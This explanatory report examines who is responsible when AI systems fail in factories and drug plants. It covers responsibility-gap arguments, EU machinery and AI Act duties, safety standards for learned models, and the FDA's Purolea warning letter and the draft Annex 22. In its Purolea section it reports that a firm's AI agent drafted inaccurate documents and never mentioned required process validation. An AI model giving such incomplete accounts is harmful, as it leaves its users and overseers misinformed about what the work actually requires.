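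The participants were not trained supervisors, and no real drone crashed. The researchers did not ask about the company that ran the drones. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups, so the people who felt less responsible did not clearly shift the blame to the developer. Ratings of the AI system's responsibility did differ between the group with one option and the group with six, although the paper's abstract reports no change.

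### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the people involved had little influence or knowledge, perhaps nobody is responsible. Matthias made the best-known argument for this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we hold the makers and users of a machine responsible because they can predict what it will do. A learning machine develops its own rules from data, so its maker and user cannot predict its behaviour, and holding them responsible for it would be unfair. Matthias did not think society would give up such machines, and concluded that society faced a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

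The argument applies to part of what happens on the circuit-board line. Nobody wrote a rule to pass cracked joints, and the engineers may be unable to explain why the model passed this one.

Critics deny that this leaves a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. A more practical objection is that a plant owner can be responsible for the model's errors as a whole without predicting each one. The owner cannot know which defective boards the model will miss tomorrow, but knows from tests that it will miss about seven. The owner accepts those misses by switching the model on, much as an employer accepts that staff will sometimes make mistakes.

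A defender of Matthias can reply that the known error rate comes from old data. At Siemens, models that met a 1% limit on missed defects in testing missed at least 5% on newer boards. But that kind of decline is foreseeable, and a plant can watch for it. If no competent engineer could have expected a failure, it may be true that nobody deserves blame for it. Somebody still has to explain the failure to the customer and prevent the next one, and the plant owner can assign that duty before anything goes wrong.

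A responsibility gap can also arise without any learning machine. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts people as responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses a similar definition and shows that a group's decision can leave no member responsible under it.

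Suppose the cracked board had never come up in the random check. The labels were wrong and the threshold was too high, so correcting only the labels or only lowering the threshold to 1% would not have stopped it. Neither the labeller nor the engineer could have guaranteed a better result by doing their own job properly, but the plant owner could have by having someone check both. This gap in responsibility comes from dividing the work, and it closes once the investigation includes the owner, who divided it.

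### When the nearest person takes the blame

Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents with automated systems and the news coverage that followed. She uses the term for cases where a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

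Factories have the same conditions. The inspector's approval is recorded with a name and a time, while the reasons for a threshold may be in an integrator's old emails. The inspector also acted last, so people can easily imagine them stopping the board. The Shapley calculation follows this pattern when it assigns two thirds of the responsibility to a person who had three seconds to look. The dairy's managers blamed an operator who had followed the policy with the lowest expected cost.

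But people can use the idea to excuse too much. Some workers have the time, information and authority to prevent harm and fail to use them. If the inspector had a minute for each board but was looking at a phone, the bad label and the threshold would not excuse the inspector. Whether someone is a scapegoat therefore depends on facts that a plant can check: how long the person had, what the screen showed, and what happened to colleagues who stopped the line.

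### What would count as meaningful control?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for holding a person fairly responsible for what a system does. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted moral responsibility for its effects.

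An inspection model fails the tracking condition if it reacts to a printed label instead of the solder. A threshold fails it if it counts scrap but leaves out the customer's losses. The tracing condition requires one person to understand both the model's limits and how the plant uses it, so it fails if the AI supplier understands only the model and the plant's staff know only its use.

This account is attractive because it does not require a person to approve every action. A camera system that stops a machine before anyone can react may be under meaningful human control if competent people designed it, tested it and know when it fails. An inspector who presses "approve" every five seconds may not have that control. Douer and Meyer likewise argue that policies that only require a human in the loop are misleading, because the person may contribute almost nothing.

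The conditions are hard to apply, though, because they don't specify how much understanding is enough. A plant could send a manager on a half-day course, name that manager as the person who understands the model, and consider the conditions met. Douer and Meyer offer their human share as a test, on the premise that meaningful control requires at least some influence on the outcome. But the inspector who reverses the model at random has a share of 0.76 and responds to no reasons. In a month when the model makes no mistakes, an inspector who examines every flagged board and agrees each time has a share of zero, despite being ready to overrule the model. To tell that inspector from one who approves without looking, the plant would have to add some boards that the model has wrongly flagged and see who clears them.

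## What duties do machine-safety and AI rules give each party?

Safety law assigns duties before anything goes wrong, mostly to the companies that build a machine, change it or employ the people who work near it.

In the EU, two laws cover AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines and replaces a 2006 directive. The AI Act, from 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" ones. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the two laws fit together by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. As of December 2026, most of the relevant dates are still ahead.

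| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus takes effect |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for AI that manages workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in machinery law |

### Learning systems that protect people

Suppose a machine builder sells a robot with a camera that stops it when a person comes near. The builder must assess the risks, design the robot to meet the regulation's safety requirements, compile a technical file and sign a declaration that the robot complies. By signing, the builder takes responsibility for compliance. For most machines, the builder can do all of this without an outside examination.

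The rules are stricter for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The builder must have these checked by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, the builder's quality system or each individual machine. If the learning system is built into a larger machine, the notified body assesses only that system.

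The scope of "self-evolving" is unclear. A model that keeps learning in the plant fits the term, but one that the builder trained once and then froze may not. Four industry associations complained about this uncertainty, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

Until a suitable harmonised standard exists, the robot's camera probably needs a notified body whatever the answer. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU has recognised as a way to comply. Devices that detect people are also on a second list, where the builder can do without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, participants worried that existing standards covered the new requirements only partly, especially on AI.

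From January 2027, the builder of a learning control system must meet several specific requirements:

- The builder sets the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor an operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
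- The system must be able to record data about its safety decisions, which are kept for one year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years.

The regulation also requires builders to prevent foreseeable human errors from causing danger and to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A design that depends on an operator watching a screen all shift is therefore hard to defend.

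Builders with a certificate under the old directive can keep using it until it expires. But if the new AI requirements apply to the product, the European Commission expects builders to show that it meets those too. They can get a supplementary certificate for this.

More requirements will follow by August 2028. A note from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a builder can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that the system meets the matching requirements.

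### Why learned models fit safety standards badly

Existing safety standards assume that engineers can specify what a system must do and work out how it might fail. The main ones are IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 13849, for machine controls. Under ISO 13849, a designer rates how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. These ratings determine the required performance level, from a to e. At level d, which is common for robots, the control system must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

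Designers reach that level with components with known failure rates, duplicate circuits and automatic self-tests. The system should also fail safely. For example, if a receiver in a light curtain breaks, the machine stops as if someone had crossed the beam. Software does not wear out, so the standards try to prevent errors in it through careful development, in which engineers trace each written requirement to code and a test.

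A learned model doesn't fit this method. When the camera's model fails to detect a person, it gives the same "clear" signal as it does for an empty floor. Every component may be working correctly, leaving no fault for a self-test to find. A reviewer also can't look up the rule for recognising a person, because no engineer wrote one.

The model's miss rate must also be very low. If people approach the robot ten times an hour, the model must miss fewer than one in ten million approaches to overlook fewer than one person per million hours. By comparison, the inspection model on the circuit-board line misses seven in a hundred defective boards.

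Testing could hardly prove such a low rate. If a system runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate below one per million hours would therefore take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years on one machine. A fleet of 342 robots could do it in a year, but only if they all worked under the same conditions as the robot in question, and the builder would have to start again after retraining the model.

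Strictly, the limit in ISO 13849 covers only hardware failures, which don't include a model failing to detect a person. A builder could formally meet the numerical target with a model that misses people far more often than the limit allows. The rest of the standard is meant to prevent such design errors, but its methods suit hand-written software.

Duplicating an AI model helps less than duplicating hardware. If two cameras each miss one person in a thousand and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same person only about once in a million. But two copies of the same model can share the same errors, so both may overlook a worker carrying a large box.

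The usual way to avoid this problem is to keep the learned model out of the safety function. For example, the model steers a robot, and a laser scanner with fixed rules stops the robot when someone comes too close, regardless of the model's commands. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two international standards bodies, covers this arrangement, AI inside a safety function, and AI used to design one. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements.

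The requirements are due in a successor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which was registered as a project in May 2024. ISO/IEC has proposed Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Even when all three parts are finished, following them will not give an EU builder a presumption of compliance unless the EU recognises them as harmonised standards.

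### When the plant owner becomes the builder

Under the Machinery Regulation, a plant owner takes on the builder's duties if it builds a machine for its own use, even if it never sells one. It also takes them on if it makes a "substantial modification", which can be physical or digital. A change counts as substantial only if all of the following are true:

- The original builder did not foresee or plan it.
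- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The risk calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety controls, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Applied to a few changes a plant might make, the definitions suggest these answers, although a real case would depend on the risk assessment.

| What the plant owner does | Does it take on the builder's duties? |
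|---|---|
| Mounts a camera that flags defective boards | No, if the camera creates no new hazard |
| Lets a model adjust the oven within the range the builder allows | No, because the builder planned for those settings |
| Lets a model run a robot faster than its builder allowed, so that it needs a new scanner and different safety controls | Yes |
| Builds its own robot cell with a learned safety camera | Yes |

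In the third case, the plant owner can't escape the duties by leaving out the scanner. The definition refers to a risk that *requires* new protection, so the duties depend on whether the robot needs the scanner.

The new duties can be limited to the machine that the change affects if the risk assessment shows that the rest of the line is as safe as before. For that machine, the plant owner must do the assessment, compile the file and sign the declaration "on its sole responsibility". If the change adds a self-evolving safety system, the owner also needs a notified body.

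Integrators and AI suppliers can become builders too. Under the regulation, machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole count as one machine, so a company that joins an oven, a conveyor and a robot into a line has usually built a new machine. The company's risk assessment must cover how the machines affect each other. An AI supplier that sells safety software separately has a builder's duties for that software, because the regulation's definition of a safety component includes software.

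Responsibility is less clear when the plant owner designs a substantial modification and an integrator makes it. The duties fall on whoever "carries out" the change, which could mean either company. It helps to agree in the contract who will sign the declaration, although a contract cannot remove a duty that the law gives to one of them.

### Production AI without a safety function

Most of the AI described so far protects the plant's output, not its workers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a web edition of the official text, includes a new rule that AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or automation does not count as a safety component. The rule covers the circuit-board inspection model and normally also software that predicts bearing wear or plans the week's orders. The AI supplier then has no high-risk duties for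 the product, and the plant owner doesn't have to appoint anyone to oversee it.

An exception applies to AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a plant uses a model to predict wear on a crane's brake and stops its monthly inspections because the forecasts look good. The supplier sold the model to reduce maintenance costs, but an error could now cause the crane to drop a load on someone. Under the omnibus, the supplier's intended purpose determines whether AI has a safety function, but the exception depends on the consequences of failure. The text does not make clear which test applies when the danger comes from how a plant uses the tool.

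Even a safety component counts as high-risk under this part of the AI Act only if the product needs a third-party assessment, and many machines do not need one. In practice, the plant owner, as an employer, would have the duty to keep the crane safe.

These plants do have one general AI duty, because companies that supply or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The original act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. The omnibus weakened this requirement, and companies no longer have to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

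### Software that assigns or monitors workers

The AI Act is stricter about software that evaluates inspectors than about the model that checks the boards. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to assign tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, to monitor and evaluate workers, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. A program that identifies inspectors who clear boards slowly and reassigns them to another station is probably on the list, while one that assigns jobs to ovens is not.

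Article 26 of the act sets out what a company that uses such a system must do:

- Follow the supplier's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative.
- Assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need.
- Monitor the system, stop using it if it may present a risk, and report risks and serious incidents.
- Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
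- Inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before the system goes into use at the workplace.
- Tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a supplier that sells its first unit in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged product without meeting the high-risk requirements. Since February 2025, the act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

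A plant owner can also become the supplier under the law. If it uses a general language model to rate its inspectors, it has given the model a new, high-risk purpose and takes on the supplier's more extensive duties. The original supplier must then help by providing documentation, technical access and information about known failures. But the original supplier owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, which a sentence in the terms of use could do.

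When a plant checks how well its inspectors work with a model, the inspection software may well be a high-risk system if it scores the inspectors and compares them with each other. A supervisor who instead slips known defective boards into the day's work and counts the results by hand is not using AI to evaluate anyone.

### The dispute over moving machinery

Industry groups wanted machinery moved because they expected to have to prove conformity twice. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, says that manufacturers will no longer face "double conformity assessment" and that a typical small or mid-sized company will save up to €600,000 in the first year.

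That figure deserves some caution because DIGITALEUROPE does not show how it was calculated from its source, a 2025 study of AI standards published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The figure is also an upper limit. Much of the cost may return in 2028, because the Commission has to put matching requirements into machinery law.

The claim about two assessments is also only partly convincing. The AI Act already allowed companies to include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management, and for products that remain under its direct rules, the AI requirements form part of the ordinary product assessment. Without the change, though, builders would still have had to follow two laws, with two sets of standards and possibly two interpretations of the same safety function. Avoiding that is a real benefit, though nobody can say how large. *Machinery Regulation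 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, describes the change as a reorganisation of the duties whose real effect will depend on rules the Commission has yet to write.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) made the opposite case in Social Europe. Its example is a forklift with an AI emergency brake that fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but there is no record of why the system failed. The ETUC argues that machinery will now have no AI-specific rules until 2028, that the new rules could be weaker, and that standards can't fill the gap because they only explain how to meet existing legal duties.

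The argument about timing is weaker than it looks. The AI Act's duties for AI in machinery had not started, and the omnibus also postponed the duties for products that stayed under the act, to August 2028. The postponement makes workers wait an extra year, and they would have waited just as long if machinery had stayed under the act.

The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems and requires data on their decisions to be kept for a year, so the ETUC also overstates the gap when it says the regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. But the regulation has no counterpart to the AI Act's rules on training data. Its records exist "exclusively" to show compliance to authorities that ask for them, and the forklift driver and the safety representative would get no right to see them.

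The unions have a stronger case about the content of the future rules. The AI Act had already set out the duties, but now the Commission has to draft them, and the old ones do not come back into force if it misses the deadline. The new requirements will also cover only AI that counts as high-risk. If "self-evolving" turns out to exclude frozen models, and a standard later lets builders assess person-detecting cameras themselves, many learned safety systems could fall outside the new rules. That seems a bigger danger than the narrower definition of a safety component that worries the ETUC, since an emergency brake clearly exists to prevent injury.

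The move also removes duties from the plant owner. Under the omnibus, the Commission must carry over the requirements for the AI system and its supplier, but it does not have to carry over Article 26, which covers the company that uses the system. From 2028, the AI Act will require a plant owner to appoint a competent person to oversee AI that ranks its inspectors, but not AI that keeps a robot from hitting them.

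Both sides had already argued about the Machinery Regulation itself. According to IBF Solutions, the industry associations asked to delay the rules on learning safety systems by at least 24 months, partly because the official guidance was unfinished. The ETUC replied that notified bodies can qualify to assess such machines without harmonised standards by showing that their staff are competent and trying out their procedures on test models. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason.

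### What employers owe their workers in any case

Whatever happens to the AI rules, the plant owner has duties as an employer. A 1989 EU directive (89/391/EEC) makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of work, even if they hire outside safety experts and even though workers have their own duties to be careful. Another directive, 2009/104/EC, requires employers to provide suitable equipment and maintain it so that it stays safe. A plant owner that knows its safety camera fails in dim light therefore can't keep using it in those conditions just because the builder signed a declaration.

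The United States places more of the responsibility on the employer. The federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, does not approve machines before they go on sale. Its rules require employers to guard dangerous machinery, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 adds a general duty to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. When a machine relies on a learned model, an employer could argue that a hazard was not "recognized" because nobody knew, for example, that the camera failed to detect people carrying boxes. That argument fails once the supplier has sent a warning or the plant has recorded a near miss, so the plant's incident records can determine which hazards it has to fix.

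British law divides the duties more widely. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer in court has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Companies that design, make or supply equipment for use at work also have duties. A machine builder can be relieved of some of them if the customer promises in writing to take specified safety steps, so a plant owner that agrees to test a camera on site may also be accepting some legal responsibility. Great Britain has not adopted the EU's Machinery Regulation, although EU machinery rules apply in Northern Ireland.

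American workers must follow safety rules, but OSHA can fine only their employer. In Britain, an operator who covers a safety camera to keep the line moving can be prosecuted, and so can a manager who agreed to it.

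## What do medicine-making rules show about naming a responsible person?

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules have long specified in advance who at a drug manufacturer must approve a procedure, a material or a batch. They also cover areas such as building cleanliness, staff training, laboratory tests and records. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) notes that companies have moved from paper to computers, and now to AI, to carry out duties that date from the 1970s.

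Patients cannot tell whether a tablet contains the right dose, and the plant cannot test every tablet because many tests destroy the sample. Testing 20 tablets from a batch of a million reveals little about the others unless the plant made them all in the same controlled way. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules therefore cover the whole process. They also give the final decision on releasing a batch to a department other than production, because production managers have orders to fill and may be tempted to release a doubtful batch.

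In the United States, that department is the quality unit. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, part of the federal drug regulations, lets it approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, including drugs a contractor makes for the company. It must also approve or reject the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires it to review and approve all production records.

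The quality unit must approve or reject a specification whether an employee, a consultant or a language model drafted it. The EU also requires a named individual, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch before it goes on sale.

### The Purolea case

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the plant in October 2025 and sent the owner a warning letter on 2 April 2026. According to *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), the firm had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how staff should make and check each batch. The FDA cited the firm for failing to review these documents under section 211.22(c), which covers procedures and specifications.

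The firm had also sold its drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a process reliably produces drugs to specification. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

The FDA did not forbid Purolea to use AI, but if the firm resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. The FDA also told the firm to give notice before restarting and advised it to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation.

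Many of the other violations had nothing to do with AI. The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading door that opened the production area directly to the outdoors. The firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It had not adequately tested types of ingredients that have caused fatal poisonings elsewhere when contaminated. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Two products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, lacked required FDA approval.

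By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs and had committed to stop distributing them. Some of its unexpired products were still on the market, so the FDA asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications.

### What the case can and cannot show

Purolea's reply did not excuse the firm. The FDA treated the missing validation as Purolea's violation, regardless of what the agent had told the firm.

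The missing validation also shows a limit of reviewing AI output. A reviewer can find a wrong temperature in a written procedure, but will notice that a validation study is missing only if they know there should be one. Kalie Richardson, an attorney interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thought the FDA objected to the lack of review, not to drafting with AI. Richardson's impression was that at the firm "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong". If that is right, having Purolea's quality unit sign every page would have changed little.

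The case does not show whether AI made the plant worse. A firm that skipped microbial tests might well have skipped validation without an AI agent, although the agent's fluent documents may have given the owner false confidence. The FDA blacked out what appears to be the agent's name and did not report what the firm had asked it, so the agent may have given a wrong answer or the firm may never have asked the relevant question. Richardson called the documents "completely inaccurate", but the FDA did not identify a specific error in them.

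It also isn't a fair test of the quality unit as a safeguard, because this one barely did its job. Other plants have the same weakness. In August 2026, Eglovitch reported in *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues* that insufficient oversight by quality units was a recurring issue in a group of recent FDA warning letters. A company can therefore have the department the law requires and still get very little oversight from it. The FDA sends these letters to plants where it has found serious violations, so they can't be used to estimate how often quality units fail.

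Reports differ on whether the Purolea letter was the first FDA warning letter to concern AI. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* presents it as the first, but NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts three earlier letters that mentioned AI. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) that earlier letters dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device. According to DLA Piper, the FDA had never before cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to carry out its GMP duties. Outsourced Pharma (2026) adds that no earlier letter had a separate section on the misuse of AI.

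### Europe's draft rules for AI

The FDA applied general rules to AI after something had gone wrong, while European regulators are trying to write specific rules before that happens. In July 2025 they published a draft annex to the EU's GMP guidelines, and the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on it until October. Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international network of medicine inspectorates.

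The six-page text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers machine learning in "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be static, meaning it doesn't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A frozen model that inspects vials for cracks would normally qualify. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use any other kind of model in critical applications, and it names generative AI and large language models among those excluded. Manufacturers may use language models for less important work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

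The draft spreads responsibility over several roles.

| Who | Main responsibilities under the draft |
|---|---|
| Process expert | Answers for the description of the model's intended use and for the acceptance criteria; helps to plan the test |
| Drug manufacturer | Holds and reviews the documents on training and testing, even if a supplier did the work |
| Developers | Stay away from test data set aside before training |
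| Operator who acts on the model's output | Carries out duties written into the intended use, if the plant has tested the model less thoroughly |

The process expert comes closest to being the responsible person, but the draft does not define who qualifies as a process expert. It also requires that the intended use and acceptance criteria be approved before testing begins, without specifying who must approve them.

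The description of the intended use must cover the model's known limitations and the data it will receive, including rare variations. Where it makes sense, the plant divides these data into subgroups, for example by site, equipment or type of defect. An investigator can then compare the description with what happened. If a plant used a model on glass vials and the description covered only plastic ones, the mistake lies with whoever extended the model's use.

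### As good as the people it replaces

A clause headed "No decrease" requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The plant therefore has to know how well its people perform. The consultant Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that most organisations have never measured this. Visual inspection of injectable drugs is an exception, because the EU's rules for sterile medicines require plants to test their inspectors at least once a year on samples with known defects. Few plants are likely to have similar figures for people who review documents or investigate faults.

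Even with a baseline, the comparison takes a lot of defective product. Suppose a plant's inspectors catch 85% of cracked vials, and the plant tests a model on 50 cracked ones. The model must catch at least 47 for the plant to be 95% confident that the model's true detection rate is above 85%. A model with a true rate of 93% would reach 47 only about half the time, so the plant would often reject a model that outperforms its inspectors.

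A larger test would solve this, but the draft also requires enough test data for each subgroup. If one kind of crack turns up once a week, collecting 50 examples takes almost a year. The draft lets the manufacturer choose the confidence level, and a manufacturer in a hurry could set it low.

The test data must also be independent. If the plant splits them off from a larger pool, it must do so before training starts, and the developers must never have had access to them. The plant must log who opens the files and how often it uses them for testing. Someone who may have seen the test data may help train the same model only alongside a colleague who has not. The draft suggests checking the labels with several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests.

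These precautions prevent developers from tuning a model to the test, but they do not guarantee that the model will keep working later. At Siemens, the circuit-board models met their targets on randomly chosen older data but then missed too many defects on newer data. Randomly splitting a pool of data before training would satisfy the draft's rule on independence but could hide the same problem. The draft's other option, collecting test data after training, is a better safeguard.

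The draft also says that during testing, the system should log a confidence score for each result where applicable, and that the plant should consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. It does not require anyone to check that the scores are calibrated. Reviewers must also check that the features that drove the decisions were relevant.

Once the model is in use, the plant has to monitor its performance and check that the incoming data still resemble the data it was designed for. If the model, the process or the objects it examines change, for example because the vials come from a new supplier, the plant must decide whether to test the model again and document that decision.

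### What the reviewer has to do

Two clauses apply when a person makes the decision with the model's help. If the plant has tested the model less because a person decides, it must write that person's responsibility into the intended use. It must also monitor the person's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on the risk and how well the plant has tested the model, someone may have to check every output.

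A plant that relies on the reviewer instead of on tests of the model must therefore produce evidence about the reviewer. Few of the rules in other industries require this.

The word "consistent" is a weak point, however, because a reviewer who approves everything is consistent. Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers notice specific errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A reviewer would then qualify for only one system, in one version and for one use, and would need reassessment if any of these changed.

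Even a careful reviewer cannot detect some errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The model had learned from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave a low or medium rating when words such as "sterile" were missing, although some of the deviations were high-risk.

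Checking every output did not catch the error, because it was visible only in the pattern across outputs. The draft's requirement to monitor whether inputs still fit the intended use is aimed at this kind of failure. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. The account comes from a consultant who does not name the client, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

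### The dispute over language models

EMA (2026) reported that the draft drew about 1,300 comments. One of the main objections, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*, was that the rules should not prohibit a whole technology. In *LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, LifeFactFuture, a Finnish research and industry consortium, complained of "black and white categorical bans" and warned that European companies would fall behind those in countries such as the United States.

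The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) argued that manufacturers should be free to use adaptive and generative models in critical work if they could justify it based on the risk. It objected to sorting every use into "critical" or "non-critical", since risk comes in degrees, and pointed out that the draft never defines "direct impact".

That gap matters for a case like Purolea's. A specification determines which batches pass, so writing one seems critical, and the draft rules would then prohibit using a language model for it. But if the quality unit checks and approves every line, a manufacturer could argue that the model's impact is only indirect. The FDA's letter allows this use as long as the quality unit clears the result.

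Determinism is also a poor measure of safety. A deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time, and drug plants already rely on biological tests whose results vary. But the requirement clearly helps investigators, who can run the same image through the model again and get the same result.

The better argument for the ban is that the draft's other safeguards hardly work for language models. Drapeau, who doubts the ban will survive, describes the difficulties. A manufacturer cannot prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A language model's explanation of its answer is more generated text and may not reflect how the answer arose. The probability the model assigns to a word does not measure whether a statement is true. The supplier may also change a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing. Most of these difficulties would remain even with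 better models, because they concern what the manufacturer can find out. A supplier could remove some of them, for example by guaranteeing a fixed version.

Drapeau, who advises drug companies on qualifying their staff to use AI, concludes that accountability will in any case rest with the person who signs. This accurately describes GMP and fits the FDA's treatment of Purolea. It is less convincing as a safeguard, because signing does not equip a person to find an error. Drapeau acknowledges that reviewers may have to catch failures they cannot see.

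EMA has taken the objections seriously. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, said the drafting group would decide whether to judge models by their impact and the available controls instead of by their type. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 where EMA put this question to outside experts. It asked them how reliably technical "guardrails" can prevent invented data, how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the controls.

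At the Annex 22 workshop, experts spoke in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed their contributions in private on the second. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations to lead all six topics, including human oversight and accountability. These speakers know the plants best, but their associations' members also want the ban lifted.

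The text is still a draft as of early December 2026. EMA had expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 for publication. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the text to the European Commission. Until publication, the ban on language models in critical work is a proposal, and manufacturers must apply the existing GMP rules.

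### Could other industries copy this?

The full approach would be expensive for most plants. It requires process experts, people who can test models and staff to keep the records, and nobody may both train and test the same model. A large company can manage this. In Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad*, staff at the drug company Roche describe how production, quality control and supply departments each answer for their own data under standards set by a central data office. A circuit-board maker with 60 employees might have one quality manager, who would have to fill several of the roles.

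Even drug companies find parts of the draft too burdensome. ISPE argued that checking every output could discourage manufacturers from using machine learning, and suggested software that alerts experts only when results look unusual. This would save time, but it would not have helped with the packaging site if the software had compared each rating only with that site's own history.

A drug plant also makes fewer decisions. It releases a whole batch at once, so a person can spend hours on the records. The circuit-board line makes thousands of decisions a day, too many for anyone to review each that closely. Plants with lines like this would do better to require approval for the few decisions that affect every board, such as setting the flagging threshold, choosing the model version and using the model on a new product.

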